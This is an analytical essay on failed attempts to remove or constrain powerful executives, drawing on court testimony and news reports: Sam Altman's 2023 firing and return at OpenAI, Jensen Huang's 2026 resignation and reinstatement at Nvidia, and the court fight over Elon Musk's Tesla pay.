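Researchers would also need each company's spending on compliance and training, which regulators could collect in confidence. Compliance costs equal to 1 per cent of a small developer's training costs would hardly deter it, but 20 per cent might. A cluster of models trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would suggest that developers are limiting training to avoid the rules. Surveys of business customers could show whether they reject small suppliers for legal reasons or because the leaders' models are better. If a government introduces licensing, the most useful comparison will be between how long a new company waits for its first approval and how long an established one waits for its next.

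## How OpenAI's employees helped reverse the firing of Sam Altman

The laws on frontier AI leave the choice of chief executive to each company's board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board was unusually free to make that choice, yet its dismissal of Sam Altman lasted less than a week. Most of the people involved testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, so much more is known about this failed dismissal than about most others.

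### The board's case against Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. Its independent directors held no shares, and investors couldn't vote them out. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that it was "structured to resist pressure from investors", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

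By November 2023 the board's six members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: McCauley, the researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman.

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He told lawyers that removing him had not been feasible until several directors left for other reasons and Altman's friends lost their majority. At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing message, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

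Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Toner cited "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, as CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon* (2026) reported. Former director Shivon Zilis said the board had been extremely concerned that management released ChatGPT without communicating with the directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, though he said he didn't profit from it.

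Altman denies that he was dishonest. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

Nearly every witness had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever now run rival AI companies, and Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision. But Sutskever also had a financial reason to protect OpenAI, because he held about $7 billion of its shares, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His memo is also less reliable because he relied on what Murati told him and did not speak to the other people it named. He later said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

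### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors voted on 16 November and announced the dismissal the next day, a Friday. In its statement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It named Murati interim chief executive. Brockman lost his post as board chair but could have stayed as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three others, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, left the same day, as SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported.

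On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had not fired Altman for malfeasance or over concerns about finances, safety or security. He described a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, but staff heard little about what Altman had done.

Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. At one meeting, executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes.

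The board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but the talks soon ended because of what Sutskever called practical obstacles. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear said the process that led to the dismissal had "seriously damaged our trust" and promised to investigate it, according to PYMNTS.

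Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he made the offer to keep OpenAI from collapsing and Microsoft from losing its investment.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the board that they might resign and join Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for the whole staff, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. More than 500 people had signed when the letter became public, and 747 of 770 had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was one of them. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still refused to give way, and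 some of OpenAI's investors sided with the employees.

Late on Tuesday, 21 November, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. The terms fell short of the letter's demands. D'Angelo kept his seat, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

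In court, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and giving Nadella a say in choosing the new one. OpenAI's lawyer had Altman clarify that the old board had itself dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both descriptions can be right, because the directors held the legal power to dismiss Altman throughout the period from Friday to Tuesday, and they used the same power to reverse their decision when the consequences of keeping to it became too serious.

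### Why 747 people signed

The letter shows what employees demanded, but they could have signed it for different reasons. If they were loyal to Altman, the board had misjudged how much support he had. If they mainly wanted to save the company, they might have backed any leader who could keep it together.

The people who quit on Friday are the best evidence that employees were loyal to Altman. They gave up their jobs before Microsoft had made an offer and before anyone could know that hundreds of colleagues would threaten to follow. But there were only four of them, and Brockman had a grievance of his own. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If the reports were accurate, some of the support that appeared on Monday resulted from a campaign. This is weak evidence, though, because she was repeating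 what others had told the board.

**Fear of collapse.** Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year, written the case against him and voted to dismiss him, so he is unlikely to have signed the employees' letter out of loyalty. He testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would not survive otherwise, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Murati also signed, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

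This fear can cause the collapse people are afraid of. Suppose an engineer values her job at 10 if most of her colleagues stay and at 0 if most of them leave. Staying is worth 10(1 − q) to her, where q is her estimate of the chance that most will leave. If the best job she could find elsewhere is worth 3, she stays unless q is above 0.7. Then Microsoft offers to hire the whole staff under Altman, which raises the value of leaving to 7. Now she leaves if q is above 0.3, and a letter with 500 signatures could easily persuade her that it is, even if her opinion of Altman hasn't changed.

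Microsoft's offer therefore made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. It also weakened the board's reason to hold out. The directors had no shares to lose and might have accepted the end of OpenAI for the sake of its mission. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, Altman would run much the same team at a company where the nonprofit had no authority over him.

Altman's dismissal put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale gave employees, particularly long-serving ones, a strong financial reason to want him back, and it went ahead after his return. Sutskever said he had not been worried about his own shares that weekend, but that is little evidence of how employees who were counting on the sale to buy a house felt.

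The employees' financial motives are hard to separate from their fear that the company would collapse, because a collapse would have wiped out most of the value of their shares. But the share sale can't explain all of the signatures. OpenAI had grown quickly in 2023, so many signers were recent hires with few or no shares to sell.

The employees who signed the letter complained that the board hadn't provided evidence for its allegations. Murati also asked the directors for a fuller justification, even though she had given Sutskever many of the details. The directors had a 52-page memo but kept it from staff, perhaps to protect their sources. Employees therefore had to decide whether to support a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusations against him.

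It is unclear whether an explanation would have changed the outcome. Sutskever and Murati knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, yet both signed the employees' letter, which suggests that knowing the case was not enough when everyone else seemed about to leave. But if all 770 employees had known it on Friday, fewer might have threatened to leave, which would have given Sutskever and Murati less to fear.

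The evidence for **peer pressure** is indirect. As the number of signatures rose, signing became safer and refusing became more conspicuous, especially for someone who expected Altman to return. This may help explain the last 200 or so signatures better than the first 500. Signing also didn't commit anyone to leaving, because the letter said only that employees "may choose to resign".

Fear that the company would collapse is the best-supported explanation, because the two signers who gave the fullest evidence described it and had reasons not to sign out of loyalty. But they were senior executives and may not have been typical. Records of the order in which people signed, matched with their start dates and shareholdings, would help show why others did. Money probably mattered a great deal if long-serving employees with valuable shares signed first, as peer pressure probably did if people signed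 team by team, soon after their managers.

### What the outside review found

In December 2023 OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings, but not the report itself.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion and had described their reasons accurately in public, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and gave Altman back his board seat.

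The summary does not settle whether Altman misled the directors. The published findings fit a breakdown in trust caused either by his lying or by the directors wrongly suspecting him of it. Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

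Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, were also in an awkward position. They had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, and the employees' letter had suggested Taylor as a director. If they had concluded that Altman should go, they would have risked a second revolt. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but honest directors could still have known that the company might not survive a conclusion against Altman.

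WilmerHale found that the directors had fired Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, completing an inquiry, or letting him answer their concerns. In his testimony, Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience. He said he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

### Altman's power before and after

Altman said on a podcast in 2024 that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure. His gains look more mixed on the four measures of power.

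| Measure | Early November 2023 | End of 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time in office | Four of six directors were ready to remove him | A new board had declared full confidence in him | Still chief executive, after a lawsuit that sought his removal had failed |
| Control over appointments | He and Brockman held two of six board seats | Only one director who had voted to dismiss him remained | Brockman, his closest ally, ran daily operations |
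| Money | A planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion | Investors valued it at $157 billion | Investors valued it at $852 billion |
| Veto players | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, with conditions from two states |

The growth in OpenAI's value is the weakest evidence of the firing's effects. ChatGPT was already a great success by November 2023, and investors were also putting large sums into other AI companies. Altman would probably have had far more money to spend by 2026 even if nobody had tried to dismiss him.

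The change in the board is better evidence that the firing backfired. Three of Altman's four opponents on the board lost their seats within days, and he regained his own less than four months later. Brockman did not rejoin the board with him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Fidji Simo, who joined the board in March 2024, later took a senior executive post under Altman.

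But November 2023 is a misleading starting point, because Altman's hold on the board was unusually weak that month. The board had nine members at the start of the year, and his four opponents could not have outvoted the other five. Three directors then left, which gave the four a majority. If they had not acted, Altman would presumably have helped choose directors for the empty seats, and he might have regained a safe majority without a crisis.

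Toner's board seat was also in doubt before Altman was fired. She had published an article criticising OpenAI in October 2023, and Sutskever said he had discussed her removal with Altman and had supported it at one point.

Altman's critics on the staff left more slowly. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Pachocki, who had resigned on the day of the firing, replaced him as chief scientist. Murati stepped down that September, on the same day as two senior research leaders (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI*). During 2024 the company also dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and its AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked. She chose to leave because she saw no other job at OpenAI where she could do the same work.

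There is little evidence that Altman forced people out for opposing him, although these departures resemble the purges that follow failed coups. Sutskever said he left because he had a new idea that was better suited to a new company. Campbell described a gradual shift from research to commercial products during her years at OpenAI. Understanding AI noted in November 2023 that the company had already moved computing power away from research groups to meet demand for ChatGPT. The four directors might have objected to the end of the safety teams if they had kept their seats, but they had not stopped the earlier shift.

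Outsiders also gained some power over OpenAI. The company had planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business as part of a restructuring, but dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October the two states let it restructure on conditions, including that the nonprofit keep the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. So although Altman answered to a friendlier board, he had less freedom to change the rules it worked under. The firing may have drawn the states' attention to OpenAI's governance, though they would have had a say in the restructuring anyway.

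### Brockman's wider role

By August 2026 Brockman was running much of the company day to day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. He answered only to Altman. He had taken charge of products when Simo went on medical leave, and a reorganisation then gave him almost all of the commercial operation. Simo, Lightcap and the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had all left or announced that they would.

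A capable deputy normally makes a leader easier to replace. If OpenAI were worth 100 under Altman and 95 under Brockman, and Brockman were willing to stay, the board would have much less to fear from losing Altman than it did in 2023. But Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal that year. If he did so again, the board would lose both men and the company might be worth 70. Brockman's promotion gives OpenAI a successor if Altman retires, but could make dismissing Altman riskier.

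Parekh thinks the changes were a deliberate reorganisation ahead of selling OpenAI shares to the public, which the company aimed to do in 2027. The executives who left in 2026 had mostly joined or risen after the crisis, and nothing suggests they had opposed Altman. The link between Brockman's new role and the events of November 2023 is therefore weak, except that those events gave Altman unusually good evidence of Brockman's loyalty.

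### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to the nonprofit. The suit was a second attempt to remove Altman, this time by someone with no vote on the board.

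The trial lasted three weeks. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that in May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The verdict made OpenAI safer, mostly by removing a danger the lawsuit itself had created, so it mainly put Altman back where he would have been if Musk had never sued. The suit would have backfired only if it had given Altman something extra, such as a ruling that protected him from other challengers. The finding that Musk missed a deadline gives Altman little protection against a state attorney general or a future board.

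The trial also hurt Altman. Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had said under oath that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman said he disagreed. The jury never had to decide who was right, so the verdict did not clear him. In April, shortly before the trial, *The New Yorker* had published an investigation into whether he could be trusted. Harrison Dupré described his alleged dishonesty as a widely discussed trait. Customers and investors have shown little sign of leaving because of it, but a future board could use the sworn testimony against him, which is evidence the 2023 directors had neither gathered nor published.

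Musk gained no power over OpenAI from the case. Brockman's role grew in the months around the trial, but that was because other executives left. The suit looks like a plain failure that did some damage to the reputations of people on both sides.

### Which view fits best?

The view that a failed attempt reveals existing power best explains why the board gave way. On 16 November, the day before the board fired Altman, OpenAI already depended on Microsoft's money and on researchers whom Microsoft could hire. Unlike Travis Kalanick at Uber, Altman had no large block of votes. His power came from employees and investors, and the directors learned only after firing him that the board needed those groups more than they needed it.

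The view that the board would have succeeded with more careful execution has more support here than in many failed dismissals, because the outside review and one of the directors who led the attempt both criticised the process. A completed inquiry might have persuaded some staff, and talking to Microsoft beforehand might have delayed its offer. But Sutskever kept the plan secret because he thought Altman would stop it. The board would have had to warn its allies without alerting Altman, and the person it chose as interim chief executive wanted Altman to stay despite knowing the complaints at first hand.

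The firing probably also backfired to some extent. Altman's opponents on the board lost their seats sooner than they otherwise would have, and his new directors had seen what happened to the old ones. His gain in power was clearest in 2024. By late 2026, the states' conditions, OpenAI's growth and three years of staff turnover had affected his power at least as much, and he might well have rebuilt a friendly majority on the board even without the firing.

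## How investors helped keep leaders in place at Nvidia and Tesla

OpenAI's directors did not answer to investors, but most companies' directors do. At Nvidia, shareholders can vote directors out, and a fall in the share price costs those shareholders money at once. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker and had led it for 33 years, resigned in November 2026. The board took him back 11 days after announcing his departure. At Tesla, Elon Musk waited almost two years to recover pay that a court had cancelled. By then the company had moved to a state where a similar lawsuit would be much harder to bring.

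### Huang's resignation

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence had linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. Some officials suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security. According to Hanson, in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*, no public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, and China has dismissed the allegations. He later told the Senate that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy and had never given her confidential information (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

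In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla, then worth about $56 billion. Shareholders voted that June to ratify the package again and to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. In October 2025 Tesla's chair warned that Musk might leave if shareholders rejected a new package, worth up to about $1 trillion in stock. They approved it the following month with more than 75% of the vote.

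Nvidia announced the resignation the next morning without giving a reason. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the company's first board chair. Jones later called the resignation voluntary, but Tian and colleagues say Huang left under pressure from the board. If Jones is right, the board's attempt to constrain Huang began only when it refused to take him back.

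Nvidia's shares fell 12 to 14 per cent when the market opened on 12 November but were down only about 4 per cent by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

On 17 November Huang wrote on X that he would be honoured to return if the board thought it best. Hours later Jones told investors at the start of a call that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Jones said that Huang's personal behaviour had been inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, and that the board had hired a search firm to find a permanent successor (The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026)). Jones refused to take questions about the departure (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026)). Nvidia also reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion that day, more than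 double that of a year earlier.

### Staff, investors and the president

Many employees wanted Huang back. An internal discussion that began before he resigned drew more than 1,600 comments, many in his favour (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments*). In a letter to the board, an employee warned that "irreplaceable talent" might leave (Borja, 2026, *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated*).

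But this was much weaker evidence of a walkout than the letter that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed. Nvidia has roughly 40,000 employees, so the comments would represent about 4 per cent of them even if each came from a different person and supported Huang. Kabas reported in *Affairs shattered Huang’s ‘cult of personality’ within Nvidia, current employees say* that some employees were also critical of him.

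The board's silence may have upset staff as much as Huang's absence did. Lake (2026) reported in *Nvidia staff wait 6 days for an all-hands after Jensen Huang's exit* that employees waited six days for a company-wide meeting. Jones told them only then that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a lack of candour. At least one engineer left because of the lack of transparency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit*.

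A petition for Huang's return had 150,000 signatures by mid-November and more than 180,000 by 24 November. Nobody has verified these counts, and they don't show how many signers worked for Nvidia or owned its shares. Elon Musk said he had signed.

President Trump changed his mind during those days. On 12 November he wrote that only Tim Cook of Apple could replace Huang. On 16 November he said he "would not mind" seeing Huang return, and on 22 November he publicly called for it. Trump later said he had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang (Kahn, 2026, *Incompetent or pragmatic?*). Huang testified that Trump had also phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

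The directors restored Huang to his posts on Sunday 22 November, according to a regulatory filing cited in Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026), and announced it on Monday. Nvidia said the vote was unanimous, that the board was now satisfied with his candour, and that senior levels of government had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026).

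Staff opinion alone probably didn't change the directors' minds, because the directors already knew about the comments and most of the signatures when they refused on 17 November. The falling share price and government pressure are likelier explanations. Nvidia's market value fell below $4 trillion on 12 November and was about $3 trillion by the end of the following week, while Trump went from suggesting a replacement to lobbying for Huang's return. Steve Sosnick, a market strategist quoted by Xinhua, said Huang seemed "too big to be fired", but that it was impossible to tell whether shareholders or the government had more influence.

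The board's minutes might show whether investors or Trump mattered more. If the directors were already moving towards reinstatement before Trump's call, investors probably mattered more. If they were still interviewing candidates when he called, Trump probably did.

### Did the board fail or do its job?

Critics think the board can no longer discipline Huang. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert, said the reversal showed "a total lack of backbone" and asked whether the board could trust Huang's statements after he hid an affair from it. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, accepted that Huang might be indispensable but asked what limits the directors could now place on his behaviour. Both spoke to Bomey (2026) for *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*.

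Others think the directors served shareholders. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that a board's job is to create long-term value for shareholders, and that the market's reaction suggested this board had done so. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, said Huang's absence was hurting the company more than his return would.

Both sides could be right. Suppose Huang's return adds 30 to the value of the firm, but the weaker board allows decisions that cost shareholders 2 a year and that a stronger board would have stopped. Ignoring interest, shareholders are better off for the first 15 years. If the weaker board instead fails to stop one disaster that costs 40, they are worse off. Investors can't easily price in such a mistake before it happens, although they can price Huang's return at once.

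The critics' strongest argument is about timing. The directors could have left Kress in charge and told investors that they would reconsider once the investigation ended. By reinstating Huang first, they gave up their best means of making him accept its findings. However, the company was losing value every day, and the board may not have believed it could wait. Linda Ford, who heads a professional institute for governance specialists, told Fortune that the directors were under unusual pressure because they had never prepared a succession plan. That helps excuse their decision, but the board was also at fault for not preparing a plan in the previous 33 years.

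### What a 31 per cent rise measures

Nvidia's shares closed 31 per cent higher on 23 November. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, treated the gain as the market's estimate of Huang's worth to the company. But a one-day price change can be smaller or larger than his indispensability, meaning how much more the company is worth with him than with the best available replacement.

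If investors already thought a leader might return, the firm's value will rise by less than the full difference the leader makes when the return happens. Suppose a firm is worth $4 trillion with its leader and $2.8 trillion without, a difference of $1.2 trillion. If investors think there is a one in six chance of a comeback, the shares will be worth $2.8 trillion + $1.2 trillion/6 = $3 trillion in total while the leader is away. The comeback will then add only $1 trillion.

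The gain will be larger if other good news arrives at the same time. When Huang returned, investors also learned that the president strongly supported him and that the attorney general had no evidence against him. If that news made a prosecution or harsh new export rules seem less likely, it would have raised Nvidia's value no matter who ran the company. If it added $0.5 trillion, for example, Huang's return accounts for only the other half of the $1 trillion gain.

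Nvidia had helped to finance its own customers, and investors may have expected Huang to continue. If so, a successor who promised the same might have produced some of the rise. Kress, who had reportedly clashed with Huang over his most aggressive financing plans, told investors on 17 November that the company was "rigorously evaluating" its investments and guarantees. On the day Huang returned, the cloud company CoreWeave, in which Nvidia owns shares, gained 22 per cent, and three other AI and data-centre stocks gained more than 20 per cent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026).

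In setting the price, investors also compared Huang with an interim chief executive, an unfinished search and a company in turmoil, when the right comparison was with the best available successor. A board that had groomed a deputy for years might have faced a much smaller fall.

His return also reversed less than half of the loss. According to Bomey, Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value in the weeks before 23 November and regained about $1 trillion that day. Its value was already below $4 trillion on the day the company announced his resignation, so roughly $1.5 trillion of the loss had come by then, mostly while he was still in charge. Investors may have feared the scandal and the inquiries, or doubted that spending on AI would pay off, as some already did.

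Large one-day gains often partly reverse. Phillips (2026), in *Jensen Huang Is Back and Nvidia Just Soared 31%*, found six earlier days since 2007 on which a company worth at least $500 billion gained 20 per cent. Five of the six stocks were lower a week later, though five were higher after a year. Six cases are too few to predict what Nvidia's shares will do, but they show why a single closing price is an unreliable estimate.

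The rise is still good evidence that Huang's sudden departure, without a successor, would have been expensive, because a gain of that size would be very surprising if investors thought he was easy to replace. It is weak evidence of how expensive a planned departure would be.

### Is Huang stronger than before?

Huang has his old posts back, but he also works under limits that did not exist in October.

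| Limit on Huang | October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board chair | None | Harvey Jones |
| Oversight of export rules | A compliance team in management | Also a committee of independent directors |
| Chief compliance officer | No such post | Nvidia is recruiting one, who will report to a board committee |
| Inquiry into the scandal | None by the board | Independent directors are investigating, with outside lawyers |
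| Congress | Concern about chip smuggling | Long questioning of Huang, with threats to subpoena directors |
| Threat of dismissal | Untested | The board refused to reinstate him, then gave way within a week |

The new posts and committees may matter less than they appear to. Jones can set the board's agenda and call meetings without Huang, but he has already retreated once under pressure. The compliance officer will be able to report to the directors without going through Huang, which should help them learn of problems sooner. But Huang's other changes keep information closer to him. He told the Senate that the chief security officer would now report directly to him.

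The investigation is a harder test for the directors, who have said that it will continue to its conclusion and that they have every confidence in Huang. If it finds that he misled them more seriously than they knew, they will have to choose between ignoring their own lawyers and risking another fall in the share price.

Congress has put more pressure on Huang than the board has. House members questioned him for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing two days later. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told him at the hearing that he did not care how indispensable people thought Huang was, and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all records of the matter (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Another Republican, Pete Ricketts, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors.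 A Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

Congress can restrict what Nvidia sells and make Huang testify, but it can't dismiss him. These inquiries would probably have happened even if the board had kept him on, because the reports about Megaspeed and smuggled chips prompted them. So although the inquiries limit Huang, they aren't evidence against the claim that the board's action backfired.

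The right comparison for that claim is a board that investigated Huang but left him in office. Such a board could still have threatened to remove him, and he could not have been sure that investors and the president would rescue him. Now he has good reason to expect that they would, at least for similar offences, which makes him harder to dismiss.

Huang's reinstatement did not lead to a purge like those that follow failed coups. The directors voted unanimously both to accept his resignation and to reinstate him, so the votes revealed no faction for him to remove, and Jones kept his post. Kress is more vulnerable because she had begun to review Huang's financing policies. If she leaves, or if Huang's allies replace several directors at the next elections, there will be a stronger case that the attempt to constrain him backfired.

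Huang has also become more dependent on Trump, who helped to restore him and can now ask for favours, or withdraw his support as quickly as he gave it. Huang is probably safer from his directors than he was in October, but less free to resist the White House. He returned less than two weeks ago, so nobody can tell whether either change will last.

### The ruling against Musk's pay

Nobody tried to remove Musk. In 2018 Tesla's shareholders approved a plan that gave him options (the right to buy shares at a fixed price) if the company met a series of ambitious targets. Tesla met them all within about five years. Adjusted for later share splits, the options covered about 304 million shares at roughly $23 each. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued to cancel the plan.

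On 30 January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's business court, ruled for Tornetta and cancelled the plan, which she valued at up to $56 billion. She found that Musk had dominated the negotiations, that directors close to him had approved the terms, and that Tesla had not properly told shareholders about those ties.

McCormick also rejected the argument that Tesla needed the plan to keep Musk, who already owned 21.9 per cent of the company. Every $50 billion rise in its value made him about $11 billion richer, which gave him a strong reason to stay and do well without any more shares.

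Musk had made a different threat two weeks earlier, writing that he would prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about 25 per cent of its votes. His existing shares gave him a reason to want Tesla to succeed, but he owned other companies that could take on the same projects. A leader in this position can threaten to move the most promising work without resigning.

### Tesla moves to Texas

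After the ruling, Musk advised companies never to incorporate in Delaware. In June 2024 Tesla asked its shareholders to move its legal home to Texas, where it already had its headquarters, and to approve the 2018 pay plan again. They agreed to both. Excluding the shares of Musk and his brother, about 72 per cent of the votes cast supported the pay plan, compared with about 73 per cent in 2018.

Those two figures suggest that the ruling didn't cause other shareholders to rally to Musk. They supported the plan both times, the second time with a fuller account of how the board had agreed it. But many shares had changed hands in the six years between the votes, and shareholders in 2024 also knew how well Tesla had done, so comparing the votes doesn't isolate the ruling's effect.

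The second vote did not restore the pay, because McCormick ruled in December 2024 that shareholders could not reverse a court's judgment by voting again after the trial. The case stayed in Delaware, so the move to Texas could not undo the judgment and affected only later disputes.

Texas then made such suits much harder to bring. Tornetta's case was a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. In Delaware, someone with a single share can start one. In May 2025 Texas passed a law that lets listed companies require plaintiffs to hold up to 3 per cent of the shares, and Tesla adopted the maximum within days.

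If Tesla is worth $1 trillion, a shareholder needs shares worth $30 billion to sue on its behalf. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach that amount, but apart from Musk, only a few very large fund managers hold that much alone, and they rarely sue the companies they invest in. Texas law also gives directors a stronger presumption that they acted properly. Investors can still vote against directors or bring other suits, such as for securities fraud under federal law.

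In March 2025, with other companies threatening to leave, Delaware also narrowed its legal definition of a controlling shareholder. Someone without a majority of the votes or the right to choose most directors now qualifies only with at least a third of the votes and power over management. Musk's 21.9 per cent would have fallen well short. Tesla's departure and the fear of more therefore helped weaken a constraint on leaders whose companies stayed in Delaware.

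### The new pay plan and the appeal

In September 2025 Tesla's board proposed another pay plan for Musk, worth up to about $1 trillion. He could earn roughly 424 million more shares over ten years if Tesla reached a value of $8.5 trillion and met targets such as delivering a million robots. Board chair Robyn Denholm warned shareholders that Musk might leave if they rejected the plan. Musk said he was uneasy about building many robots if shareholders could later remove him.

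More than 75 per cent of the votes cast on 6 November 2025 supported the plan. Unlike the earlier percentages, this one includes Musk's own shares, so it isn't evidence that his support had grown. Two leading firms that advise shareholders on how to vote had recommended rejecting the plan, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against it.

On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the 2018 options, by then worth about $139 billion. It held that cancelling them was too severe a remedy, because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work he could not take back. The court awarded Tesla $1 in damages and cut the fees of Tornetta's lawyers from $345 million to about $54 million. It did not overturn McCormick's findings about how the board had agreed the plan.

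When the court ruled, Musk owned a little over 12 per cent of Tesla's shares, having sold many in 2021 and 2022, partly to buy Twitter. He can raise his stake to about a fifth by exercising the restored options. If he also meets every target in the 2025 plan, it could reach about 29 per cent, giving him more than the 25 per cent of votes he asked for in January 2024. Until he meets those targets, other shareholders can easily outvote him if they vote together.

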